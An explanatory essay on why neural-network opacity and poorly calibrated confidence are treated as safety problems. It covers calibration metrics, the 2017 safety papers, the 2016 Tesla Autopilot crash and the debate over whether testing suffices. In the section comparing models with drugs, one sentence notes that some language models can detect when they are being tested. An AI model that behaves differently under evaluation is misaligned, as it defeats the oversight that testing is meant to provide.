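# Opacity and Unquantified Uncertainty in Deep Learning as Safety Problems

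## What it means for a network to be opaque or wrongly confident

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training procedure fitted to examples, rather than from rules that somebody wrote down. These networks read medical scans, steer cars and answer questions in plain language, and many do so well on average. But a network can be opaque, meaning that people cannot tell from its parameters or structure how it turns an input into an output. The confidence that comes with an answer may also be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Around 2017, several researchers began to argue that opacity and unreliable confidence are safety problems in themselves. Their argument is hard to assess without some idea of what happens inside a network, and without distinguishing several things that go by the same names.

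### What a network computes

A network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and toads takes as input a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every number by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The first layer's activations are the inputs to the second layer, and so on, until the last layer produces one raw score for each possible answer. A network is called deep if it has more than one such layer between input and output.

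The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. With m possible answers and scores z₁ to zₘ, the probability of answer k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

and the network's confidence is usually the largest of these probabilities. Scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for toad give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the answer is "cat" with 67% confidence. Triple all three scores and the answer is still "cat", but the confidence is now 95%. Nothing in the formula ties either figure to how often the network is right about cats.

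The weights start out as random numbers. For each training example the procedure computes a loss, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer: 0.4 if the photograph above shows a cat, 2.4 if it shows a toad. It then works out in which direction each weight would have to move to lower the loss, moves all of them slightly, and repeats this a great many times. What it lowers is an average. The philosopher Eamon Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, writes the quantity as

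R = E[L(f(X), Y)]

which is the expected loss L of the network f over inputs X and correct outputs Y from the training distribution. A low average is compatible with a terrible result on one case in a thousand. It is also compatible with a silly rule. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, imagines a collection of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier that learned to label everything orange as a basketball would do very well on it, even on pictures held back from training.

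### Opacity and its several senses

Duede grants that a network is fully transparent in the mathematical sense that the people who build it can print every weight and check every multiplication. But the printout doesn't show what the weights mean in terms of the network's subject. In a linear model of house prices, the weight on floor area is an amount of money per square metre, which a buyer can dispute. In a deep network, a weight connects one unnamed unit to another. Its position in the list has no meaning either, because ten units in a layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders, and the network computes the same function in each as long as their connections move with them.

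A network's training procedure is much easier to follow than the network it produces. Students in a first course write their own version of the procedure, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) observes, but the trained network is still opaque. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) goes further, arguing that designers with full access to the learning process may still not understand how the network learns, partly because small differences at the start can grow into large ones. I think the two positions are compatible only because "understanding training" can mean either knowing the rule for changing the weights or knowing why millions of applications of that rule ended at these weights.

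The word "opacity" also covers cases that have little to do with neural networks. In a 2016 article Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, in *What's happening inside the black box* (2016), labels intentional, illiterate and intrinsic. Opacity is intentional when an organisation conceals how its system works, as Google does with its search ranking, to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming the results. It is illiterate when the code is open but most people cannot read code. It is intrinsic when even experts cannot understand the system's logic, because a procedure that adjusts itself to billions of examples with thousands of properties each need not arrive at rules that a person would recognise. Disclosure laws or independent auditors could address intentional opacity, and education could address the illiterate kind. None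 of these would help with intrinsic opacity, which is the kind discussed from here on.

Intrinsic opacity may not be permanent. In *Deep opacity and AI*, Müller (2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, and reserves the term "deep opacity" for systems that no expert could ever understand. Under the standard definition, which he quotes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about the process that bears on what it can justify. A network can therefore become less opaque over time by this definition, but no definition can settle whether research will be able to make that happen.

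Opacity is a problem when people must rely on the network's output itself, as with a diagnosis, but not in every use. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a link between two families of properties of knots. They trained a network to predict one from the other. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and an analysis of which input variables mattered most led them to a conjecture. Any theorem that results is justified by its proof, so the network's inner logic is irrelevant to it.

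### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton found that researchers used "interpretable", the apparent opposite of "opaque", for quite different properties, often without defining it. Some of these properties concern how the model works. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part makes sense by itself, such as a decision tree branch that collects all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training method. For example, one can prove that training a linear model will reach a single solution, but there was no comparable guarantee for deep networks at the time.

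A model can have one of these properties without the others. A decision tree with thousands of branches is decomposable but too large for anyone to hold in mind, and a small neural network may be easier to step through. Readable parts can also mislead. In a linear model, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has input variables for old age, infancy and weak immunity. So the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not is true for some meanings of "interpretable" and false for others. For the later disputes, an inherently interpretable model is one whose actual decision rule is simple enough for a person to read and check, which is close to simulatability.

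A post hoc explanation leaves the black box as it is and adds a separate account of the output, such as a sentence, a map of the pixels that mattered, or a few similar past cases. Such an account can be helpful without being faithful to what the model computed. Lipton points out that human explanations may be no more faithful, since people may decide by one process and explain by another.

### Two sources of uncertainty, and a change of data

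A user who cannot inspect a model can still ask how sure to be of its answer. Uncertainty about the answer has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or noise in the data. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss, however many tosses they have seen. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of an unfamiliar coin that may be biased. More tosses reduce this uncertainty, but slowly. The typical error in the estimated bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses, so a hundred times as many tosses make the estimate only ten times as precise.

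The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues that neither term has a precise definition, and that a throw of a die, the textbook case of pure chance, is also a physical process. Whether uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on what can be measured. If two patients have identical records and only one recovers, more records of the same kind will not explain the difference, but a new blood test might. Developers can still use the distinction to judge whether collecting more of the same data is worthwhile. A single softmax probability does not show which kind of uncertainty is present, because 50% may reflect either chance, as with a fair coin, or a lack of knowledge.

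Ignorance is particularly dangerous under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that learned on the roads of San Francisco and then has to drive through a Boston winter. Softmax makes this worse because its outputs must add up to one. A network that reads handwritten zip codes has to divide its confidence among the ten digits even when the image shows a squashed insect. Adding a "none of the above" answer does not easily solve this, because developers do not have examples of everything that might belong under it.

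### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where they also found that networks of the time were overconfident, define perfect calibration as

P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

so that of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, 80 should be right. This is a statement about groups of answers. It does not promise anything about a particular one.

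With limited data, a given confidence may occur only once, so the usual measure sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) × |accᵢ − confᵢ|

Here n is the number of predictions, nᵢ the number in bin i, accᵢ the share of those that are right, and confᵢ their average confidence. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pⱼ of each prediction and the outcome yⱼ, which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong:

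Brier = (1/n) × Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ)²

For both measures lower is better. Suppose a network makes ten predictions, at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Share right | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 3 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49 = 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 = 0.50 |

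The expected calibration error is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.14. The squared differences add up to 2.50, which makes the Brier score 0.25. The network is right six times out of ten and its average confidence is 74%, so it is overconfident by 14 percentage points.

A weakness of expected calibration error is that it depends on the choice of bins. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) sorts nine predictions into five bins and gets an error of about 0.104. With ten bins, the same predictions give about 0.176. Most of the increase comes from one wrong answer at 92% confidence, which had been averaged with two right answers in the wider bin.

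The Brier score avoids this, and it also favors models that state their true chance of being right. If that chance is q and the model states p, its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², where lower is better, and this is smallest when p equals q. But the minimum is q(1 − q), which depends on how good the model is at the task. The score therefore mixes calibration with accuracy, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) aims to measure calibration alone.

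A second example shows how far accuracy and calibration can diverge. Pavlovic imagines ten pictures, seven of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad, and a model that answers "cat" every time with 70% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, but it is useless because it cannot tell a cat from a toad and its confidence doesn't indicate which pictures need checking. Another model that labels nine of the ten correctly but states 60% confidence each time is far more accurate but badly calibrated, with an error of 0.30. The Brier scores are 0.21 for the first model and 0.18 for the second, which would have scored 0.09 had it stated 90% confidence.

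Accuracy and calibration also diverge in real systems. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 language models 200 four-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, though several of them were reasonably accurate. The paper's other main finding, that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, is weaker because both models scored 0.103.

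All of these figures describe a model's behavior on a particular dataset. Rudner and Toner stress that a model that is well calibrated in the laboratory may not remain so on data that differ from its training data in relevant ways.

### How the two gaps compound

Good confidence estimates would partly make up for opacity. Guo and colleagues recommend them in part because, when a network's decisions are hard to interpret, users can at least use a trustworthy probability to decide which ones to check more closely. Inspecting the network could, in turn, show when a high probability is undeserved. Suppose the classifier that learned to call orange things basketballs labels a pumpkin "basketball" with 98% confidence. The user would have no reason to check the label, and if the network is opaque, looking inside it would not reveal the rule about orange. Testing it on more pictures from the original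 collection would not reveal the rule either, because every orange object there is a basketball, so both accuracy and calibration would look excellent.

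## The 2017 argument that both gaps are safety problems

A classifier that labels pumpkins as basketballs harms nobody, so showing that a hidden rule or an unjustified 98% confidence is a safety problem requires a definition of safety. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) knew of no definition for machine learning that applied beyond a particular use, so in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* they borrowed one from engineering. They posted the paper in October 2016 and published it in 2017. That year, a group working on driverless cars and two researchers concerned with how to study interpretability reached related conclusions by different routes. None of the three papers reports an experiment. They offer definitions, cases and proposals, so the argument depends on whether its premises are sound.

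### Safety as more than a low average error

Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety as minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harms. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold, so a spam filter that loses an email raises no safety issue. Risk is the severity of possible harms weighted by their known probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. Suppose a machine has injured one user in 10,000 over many years in Europe, and its maker starts selling it in the tropics, where heat might weaken a part. The maker's best guess for the new rate may still be one in 10,000, but by this definition the machine is less safe there because nobody has checked whether the true rate is far higher.

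Training a network reduces something close to risk. What developers would like to make small is the model's expected loss, R(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)], but nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the probability distribution of the inputs X and correct outputs Y. Developers therefore minimise the average loss on n training examples, which statisticians call the empirical risk:

Rₑₘₚ(f) = (1/n) × Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

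If the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as future cases, the empirical risk of a given model approaches its expected loss as the number of examples grows. Varshney and Alemzadeh give three reasons why this is not enough for safety.

Future cases may come from a different distribution than the training data, and developers may be unable to find out what that distribution is. For example, training data for surgical robots often come from well-trained surgeons performing elementary stitches, which may not resemble a real operation on a difficult patient.

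Even when the training set is drawn from the right distribution, some kinds of case are so rare that it contains none of them. The formula does not constrain the model in these empty regions of the input space. The model's output there depends on the family of functions its designers chose, and two models with identical training loss can give opposite answers.

The remaining reason is that even a model with the lowest possible expected loss may be used on only a few cases. A diagnostic model that errs on 1% of patients will err on close to 1% of a million patients. If a clinic uses it on only ten, there is a 9.6% chance of at least one error, which would make the clinic's error rate at least 10%. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, had already argued that for a handful of patients the maximum error matters more than the average. But this reason fits the definition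 badly, because the 9.6% follows from a known error rate and so is risk in the 2017 paper's sense, not epistemic uncertainty. The case against opacity and unreliable confidence therefore has to rest on shifted data and empty regions.

The loss itself is also a problem, because it measures the distance between a predicted and a correct output rather than the effects on people. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a model for approving solar panel loans to poor villagers in India. The application forms included surnames, which in that area strongly indicate religion and caste. Using the surname improved accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the decisions less fair, so a lower loss was a worse result from society's point of view.

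Varshney's earlier paper limits the argument to some applications. In what he calls Type A applications, such as diagnosis and prison sentencing, errors are serious, there are few cases, and the training data may be unrepresentative. In Type B applications, such as choosing the top news story on a web page, errors do little harm and a company can measure its average performance over millions of clicks. He saw no reason in advance for severity and uncertainty to go together, but found that they usually did. Driving fits the division poorly, because a manufacturer can collect enormous amounts of data, but a single error may kill and there are too many possible traffic situations for any training set to cover.

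### Four strategies from engineering

Engineers have four general ways of making a system safer, and Varshney and Alemzadeh look for a counterpart to each in machine learning.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, for example by keeping hydrogen out of an airship instead of guarding against sparks. In machine learning, the hazard is a quirk of the training data that the model has learned as a rule. A deep network is so complex that people can hardly predict what it will do once the quirk disappears. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore ask for models that people can interpret, so that someone can find and remove such rules. They also ask developers to use only input variables that are causally related to the outcome, which should keep the model from learning many accidental patterns.

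Their best example comes from IBM, where Varshney worked. The company wanted to predict which employees would resign within six months so it could offer some of them more money. The team insisted on a readable model and used decision trees turned into sets of rules. When they read the rules, they found that a few of the predictive variables reflected the contracts of people who had joined IBM through acquisitions and agreed to stay for a fixed period. That pattern would not hold in future, but a test on past records would not have revealed the problem.

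The example supports the demand for readable models better than the demand for causal ones. The contracts presumably did cause people to stay, so a developer who allowed only causes could still have included these variables. The rule was dangerous because the contracts were about to lapse, and somebody had to see the rule to notice this.

Varshney and Alemzadeh deny that post hoc explanation counts as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the decision rule that the model uses. If a short list of rules reproduces a network's answers in 99% of cases, the dangerous behaviour may lie in the other 1%. Deleting a bad rule from the list would also leave the network unchanged. Their objection leaves open whether an imperfect explanation is useful as one check among several, and they acknowledge that such methods are appealing for other reasons.

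They also concede that a readable or causal model may be less accurate on standard tests. But the cases in those tests come from the same distribution as the training data, and the cases a model meets in use may not. Whether it is worth accepting lower test accuracy therefore depends on how likely the distribution is to shift and how bad the effects would be, and they offer no way to calculate either.

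Safety reserves are the second strategy. A bridge builder who expects a load of ten tonnes designs for thirty. The counterpart in machine learning is to choose the model whose worst case, over a range of possible conditions, is least bad. If θ stands for the unknown conditions, R(f, θ) for a model's expected loss under them, and R*(θ) for the loss of the best model that anyone could have chosen had they known θ, the developer picks f to minimise

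max over θ of [R(f, θ) − R*(θ)]

or the corresponding ratio. Take two models and two possible conditions, with invented error rates:

| | Conditions as in training | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 30% |
| Model B | 5% | 8% |
| Best possible | 2% | 6% |

If the chance of a change is 5%, model A has the lower average error, 3.4% against about 5.2% for model B. But A may end up 24 percentage points worse than the best possible model, and B at most 3, so the formula selects B. Somebody has to list the conditions in advance, so the maximum does not include changes that nobody thought of.

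A system fails safely if it remains safe when it breaks down, as an electrical circuit does when a fuse blows. A model does this by abstaining from a prediction. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the system's core function, such as audits, warnings for inexperienced operators, and publication of the training data. Publishing the code alone would not be enough, because the data determine a model's behaviour as much as the code does.

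### When a model should hand over a case

One possible remedy is abstention, in which a model that is unsure passes the case to a person. A model usually abstains when a case is close to the decision boundary, the line in the input space where its answer changes. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept this approach where training data are plentiful, because the boundary there runs through the region where the two kinds of case overlap, so a case close to it could be either kind.

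Far from the data the trigger fails. One of the IBM records belonged to an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody else resembled him or her. Imagine a simple model, much cruder than IBM's, that computes the probability of resignation from t, the years since the last promotion:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 × (t − 5)))

The boundary is at five years, where p is 50%. Suppose the training data cover employees with up to ten years since their last promotion, and the model hands a case to a person whenever its confidence is below 80%. It then abstains on people at roughly two to eight years, even though the data contain plenty of information about such people. It gives the Australian a 99.8% probability of resignation, so no person checks the case. That figure comes from extending the curve beyond the training data, and somebody who has stayed for 17 years without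 a promotion may be the least likely of all to leave.

Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend that a person always examine a case with a rare combination of input variables, regardless of the model's confidence. This requires measuring how far the case lies from the training data, as well as the model's confidence. That is manageable for a personnel file with a dozen entries. But in a photograph almost every combination of pixel values is new, so developers would first have to decide which differences matter.

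Dan Weld, a computer scientist, made the same point about networks in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funded his research. *Explainable AI* (Davey, 2017) reports his example of a classifier trained on pictures of brown and black dogs. When given a picture of a white dog, it may classify it as not a dog with great confidence. Weld calls such cases "unknown unknowns", and a system that requests human oversight only when its confidence is low will not request it for them. Weld expects people who find such an error to ask why the system was so confident.

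Handing control to a person also takes time. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that when decisions must be made in milliseconds, no person can step in, and the only way to fail safely is to use something like a train's dead man's switch, which stops the machine in a reasonable way. They knew of no driverless car built on interpretable models.

### Probabilities in driving software

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) starts from the structure of a driverless car's software, which is typically a pipeline. A perception component turns camera and other sensor data into a description of the scene, a prediction component estimates where other road users will go, and a decision component steers and brakes. Developers can keep each component's errors within acceptable limits and still get a disaster, because an error early in the pipeline gives every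 later component false input. The paper therefore recommends that each component pass on probabilities instead of a single answer, and accept probabilities from the component before it.

The paper's example is a car approaching an intersection while an oncoming vehicle prepares to turn across its path. The perception network detects the vehicle but misses both its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. If the network passes on only its most probable description, the later components predict that the vehicle will go straight.

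A example with numbers that are not from the paper illustrates how much this matters. Suppose the perception network gives a 4% probability that the vehicle is in the turning lane, half of the vehicles in that lane turn before the car has passed, and vehicles in other lanes never do. The probability of a turn is then 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%. Suppose also that a needless stop does 1 unit of harm, a crash does 1,000, which is surely too low, and braking prevents the crash.

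| Action | Cost if the vehicle turns | Cost if it goes straight | Expected cost, hard label "not turning" | Expected cost, 2% chance of turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Brake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The car drives on when it is given the hard label but brakes when it is given the probability, even though the perception network's best guess is equally wrong in both cases.

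The calculation also shows that the proposal requires accurate estimates of very small probabilities, which developers have the fewest examples to check against. The car should brake whenever the probability of a turn exceeds 0.1%. If the network had given the turning lane a probability of 0.1% instead of 4%, the expected cost of driving on would have been 0.5, and the car would have crashed as it did with the hard label. Developers can't simply tell the car to brake more often, because, as McAllister and colleagues point out, a car designed only to avoid collisions would never move.

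They think ordinary networks do not supply such probabilities, so they propose Bayesian deep learning, which treats a network's weights as uncertain quantities. One way to do this is to switch units off at random and compare the results. They prefer Bayesian deep learning to ensembles (groups of separately trained networks) because, they argue, the uncertainties of ensembles cannot always be combined meaningfully along a pipeline.

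Varshney and Alemzadeh keep risk and uncertainty apart, though they acknowledge that some decision theorists think probabilities can express all uncertainty. McAllister and colleagues, by contrast, take that view and hold that a rational agent must be Bayesian. But Bayesian probabilities also depend on assumptions, especially in regions without data, and McAllister and colleagues list detecting a model's wrong assumptions as an open problem. They add that existing approximations can err in the dangerous direction by understating a model's uncertainty.

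Their reasons for wanting interpretability differ too. They mention engineers who must validate a car and courts that must assign liability, but their main concern is the passenger, who should be able to ask why the car suddenly moved left and be told that it was making room for a cyclist. Such an answer could reassure the passenger without giving the car's actual reason for moving. Explanations like that would make people trust a car that drives badly without making anyone safer.

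### The 2016 Tesla crash

McAllister and colleagues open with what they describe as the first fatality of an assisted driving system. They write that a perception component mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, and that this error passed to the motion planner and caused the fatal crash. Varshney and Alemzadeh use the same crash as an example of extremely rare circumstances, though they wrongly report that the truck driver died.

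On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a highway near Williston, Florida, with its Autopilot system controlling speed and steering. A truck coming the other way turned left across the road. The car passed under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and the car's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the crash in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

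The story of the white trailer comes from a Tesla statement, which DW summarised in *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016). It may be true, but the NTSB's investigators could not confirm it, and none of the images they recovered from the car's memory related to the crash. The NTSB did establish that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

McAllister and colleagues cite a different report, in which the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2017), explains why the emergency brakes did not engage. The camera system classified objects using a large set of pictures of vehicles from behind, and the side of a trailer was not a true target in that set. The radar looked for vehicles moving in the car's own direction. Automatic braking required both sensors to agree, and the designers had tuned the system to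 avoid braking unnecessarily. NHTSA found no defect. None of the dozen manufacturers it asked had designed their brakes of that period to respond to crossing traffic.

The crash is therefore a good example of an empty region, but a weak example of an unforeseeable error, since the industry knew of this limit. The requirement that both sensors agree resembles the hard labels that McAllister and colleagues criticise, because a strong signal from one sensor could not outweigh the lack of one from the other. But without a record of what the camera network computed, nobody can tell whether it had any signal to pass on, or whether probabilities would have saved the driver.

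The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed to that overreliance. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. NHTSA concluded from its reconstruction that the truck should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds. The crash is relevant to abstention because the safety of a system that hands a case to a person depends on that person's attention.

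The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers' attention more effectively. Limiting Autopilot to roads without crossing traffic would be inherently safe design in Varshney and Alemzadeh's sense, and it requires neither an interpretable network nor a calibrated one. In March 2019, another Tesla with Autopilot engaged struck a crossing semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

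### Goals that nobody can state in full

Engineers could name the danger involved in the crash, but Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, are concerned with dangers that nobody has written down. They argue that the need for interpretability arises when the formal problem given to the machine leaves out part of what people want, which they call incompleteness. For example, a clinical system may aim to lower cholesterol and ignore whether patients will keep taking the drug. For safety, the missing part is a complete list of the ways the system could fail. No one can write that list for a complex task, so no one can test for every failure.

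Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position can be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason with it. Incompleteness produces an error of unknown size and direction, which no confidence figure includes. Even if the clinical system predicts with perfect calibration that a drug will lower cholesterol, its probabilities don't show whether the patient will stop taking it. This is the best reason in any of the three papers for treating opacity as a separate problem. An explanation gives people a chance to see that the developers had the system predict the wrong thing, which even perfect probabilities would not reveal.

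It gives them no more than a chance, and Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanation only one of the ways to make such gaps visible. They also list systems that do not need it, including mail sorting by postal code, because errors do little harm, and aircraft collision avoidance, presumably because long study and use have earned the system trust. This is a considerable concession, since it means that enough experience can make up for opacity even where lives are at stake, provided the problem is well understood.

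Like Lipton in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, they object to loose use of the word "interpretable", and they propose testing claims of interpretability by experiment. In the most convincing test, real users do the real task, as when researchers measure whether doctors who receive explanations make better diagnoses. In a cheaper test, laypeople predict a model's output from an explanation and an input. The cheapest test uses no people and measures a stand-in, such as the size of a decision tree, which is reasonable only if earlier experiments have shown that the stand-in tracks human understanding. Three years later, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) still called for more rigour, after technical shortcomings had emerged in the methods it used as case studies.

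### The premises in dispute

All three papers assume that testing leaves too much unexamined. Joel Dudley disagrees in Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*. His team at Mount Sinai in New York had trained a network called Deep Patient to predict diseases from health records, and he accepts an opaque model if clinical trials can show it to be safe, since many drugs are black boxes too. The comparison holds as long as later patients resemble those in the trial. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, objects in the same article that after a serious accident no investigator or judge could accept "We just don't understand why the car did that". His objection concerns accountability, so it would stand even if testing had made accidents very rare.

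The proposal to pass probabilities down a pipeline assumes that a network's stated uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs. If it does not, the car at the intersection receives a very low uncertainty estimate when it needs a high one. Varshney and Alemzadeh's point about empty regions is a reason to doubt the assumption, but only measurements can show how often it fails.

Their preferred remedy assumes that a readable model can perform well enough to use. That is plausible for a table of personnel records but much less so for camera images, because the inputs are pixels and no short rule about individual pixels identifies a truck. The causal version also assumes that developers can tell causes from factors that are only correlated with the outcome, and that the causes will continue to operate.

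The papers disagree about post hoc explanation. Varshney and Alemzadeh exclude it from inherently safe design, McAllister and colleagues recommend heat maps of the image regions that mattered most, and Doshi-Velez and Kim would let experiments with users decide. None of the papers discusses at length the possibility that people might learn to read the trained network itself. If researchers could recover the rule that a deep network actually uses, Varshney and Alemzadeh's objection to explanations would no longer apply, and developers could inspect the rule without giving up the network.

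## The view that thorough testing is enough

Joel Dudley's comparison of opaque models with drugs reflects a more general view that people can trust a network if someone has tested its behavior often enough and in the right conditions. On this view, looking inside the network may help researchers, but safe use does not require it. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, a paper on machine learning in healthcare, Grote calls this strategy reliabilism and treats it as a rival to both explaining black boxes and building interpretable models.

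### The NIPS debate of 2017

This view was debated publicly on 7 December 2017 in Long Beach, California, at a symposium on interpretable machine learning during NIPS, one of the field's leading conferences. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, argued that machine learning does not need interpretability. NeurIPS's listing, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), names the other two speakers. Both had helped to organise the symposium, according to its proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017).

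According to a viewer who summarised the recording, LeCun mainly argued that testing is what matters. People took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Drug developers test in stages, starting with animals, and stop a trial early if too many patients die or the drug is clearly working. Caruana replied that some faults in the testing itself show up only when people can read the model, and cited a pneumonia model that had learned a dangerous rule about asthma. LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful.

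How much that concession weakens his argument depends on what counts as a test. Machine learning researchers usually test a model on held-back records, which share any flaws of the training data, as with the orange basketballs. In a drug trial, by contrast, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, and count who recovers. A similar trial of a hospital model would compare patients whose doctors used it with patients whose doctors did not, and it could reveal a harmful rule that nobody had read. The aspirin example therefore supports trials of a model's effects, but gives little support to relying on accuracy on held-back records. Caruana's side still has one advantage, because a person can find a harmful rule by reading it beforehand, while even a proper trial can reveal it only by harming some patients.

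LeCun made a related historical argument that month in a separate dispute over a speaker's charge that machine learning had become "alchemy". *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* points out that the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. It also recalls that researchers abandoned neural networks for over ten years because the networks lacked mathematical guarantees, even though they worked. But that dispute was about why training methods succeed in general, not about how a particular model produces its outputs. An engineer in James Watt's day had no thermodynamics but could take an engine apart and see what each valve did. The history is therefore a good reason to use methods before there is a theory to explain them, but a weaker reason to be unconcerned about a machine whose parts nobody can identify.

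### Medicine without mechanisms

The ethicist Alex John London makes the argument for medicine in detail. He thinks the demand for explanations suits fields such as structural engineering, where experts understand the causes well enough to calculate how much load a bridge can bear. Doctors rarely understand causes that well. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century, and lithium for half a century, without knowing how the drugs worked.

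Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until a series of clinical trials proved them wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They developed more cancer and died more often than the comparison group, so the investigators stopped the trial early. About half of the drugs that reach the last phase of testing before approval fail there. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, a careful test is better evidence than a convincing account of why something should work.

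London adds that doctors are opaque too. A clinician who adjusts a treatment for someone unlike the patients in the trial relies on associations that neither she nor anyone else can spell out. If a hospital chooses a readable model over a more accurate one, more patients get a wrong diagnosis, and he doubts that readability justifies the extra errors. Readability may even mislead, because people who can read a model's associations are tempted to take them for causes and act on them.

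He proposes a demanding standard instead. Regulators would restrict each system to the tasks on which it has been validated, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test it on data from several settings, find the limits beyond which its accuracy breaks down, run trials comparing patient outcomes with those under ordinary care, and keep auditing it in use. Good performance on held-out records alone would not be enough.

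The comparison with drugs is weakest after the trial. A drug's molecule stays the same, but a network's owner may retrain it, a hospital may buy a new scanner, and some language models can detect when they are being tested. London's audits would pick up many such changes, though only after the model had been used on patients for a while. Grote has a similar concern, arguing that opacity matters to the extent that it undermines confidence that a model will work beyond the data on which developers checked it, or worsens the decisions doctors make with machines. In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

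### Whether there is a black box problem at all

London grants that networks are opaque but denies that this matters as much as critics think. In early 2017 Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, disputed that they are opaque at all. He argued that anyone can write out a network's choice as a formula, with one number times x, plus another number times a weighted sum of x, y and z, and so on for perhaps a thousand more terms. The formula is hard to follow because, like a tax code, it encodes so much. If a network denied a prisoner parole, it should be fairly easy to show that every factor behind the decision looked somewhat sensible. McCluskey suggested that people reject such explanations because they want several things at once, such as ordinary language, no arbitrary-looking numbers, and something short enough to hold in mind, all without losing information. He thought that meeting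 some of these demands was at least as hard as building a machine with human-level intelligence.

McCluskey is right that nothing in the formula is secret, but one of his own examples shows how much the formula leaves unexplained. If the network rates people with orange hair as more likely to reoffend, that could reflect a bias in the training examples or a real regularity, and he admits that telling the two apart takes further knowledge. Someone reading the formula could at least notice that it uses orange hair, but they couldn't if the inputs were pixels.

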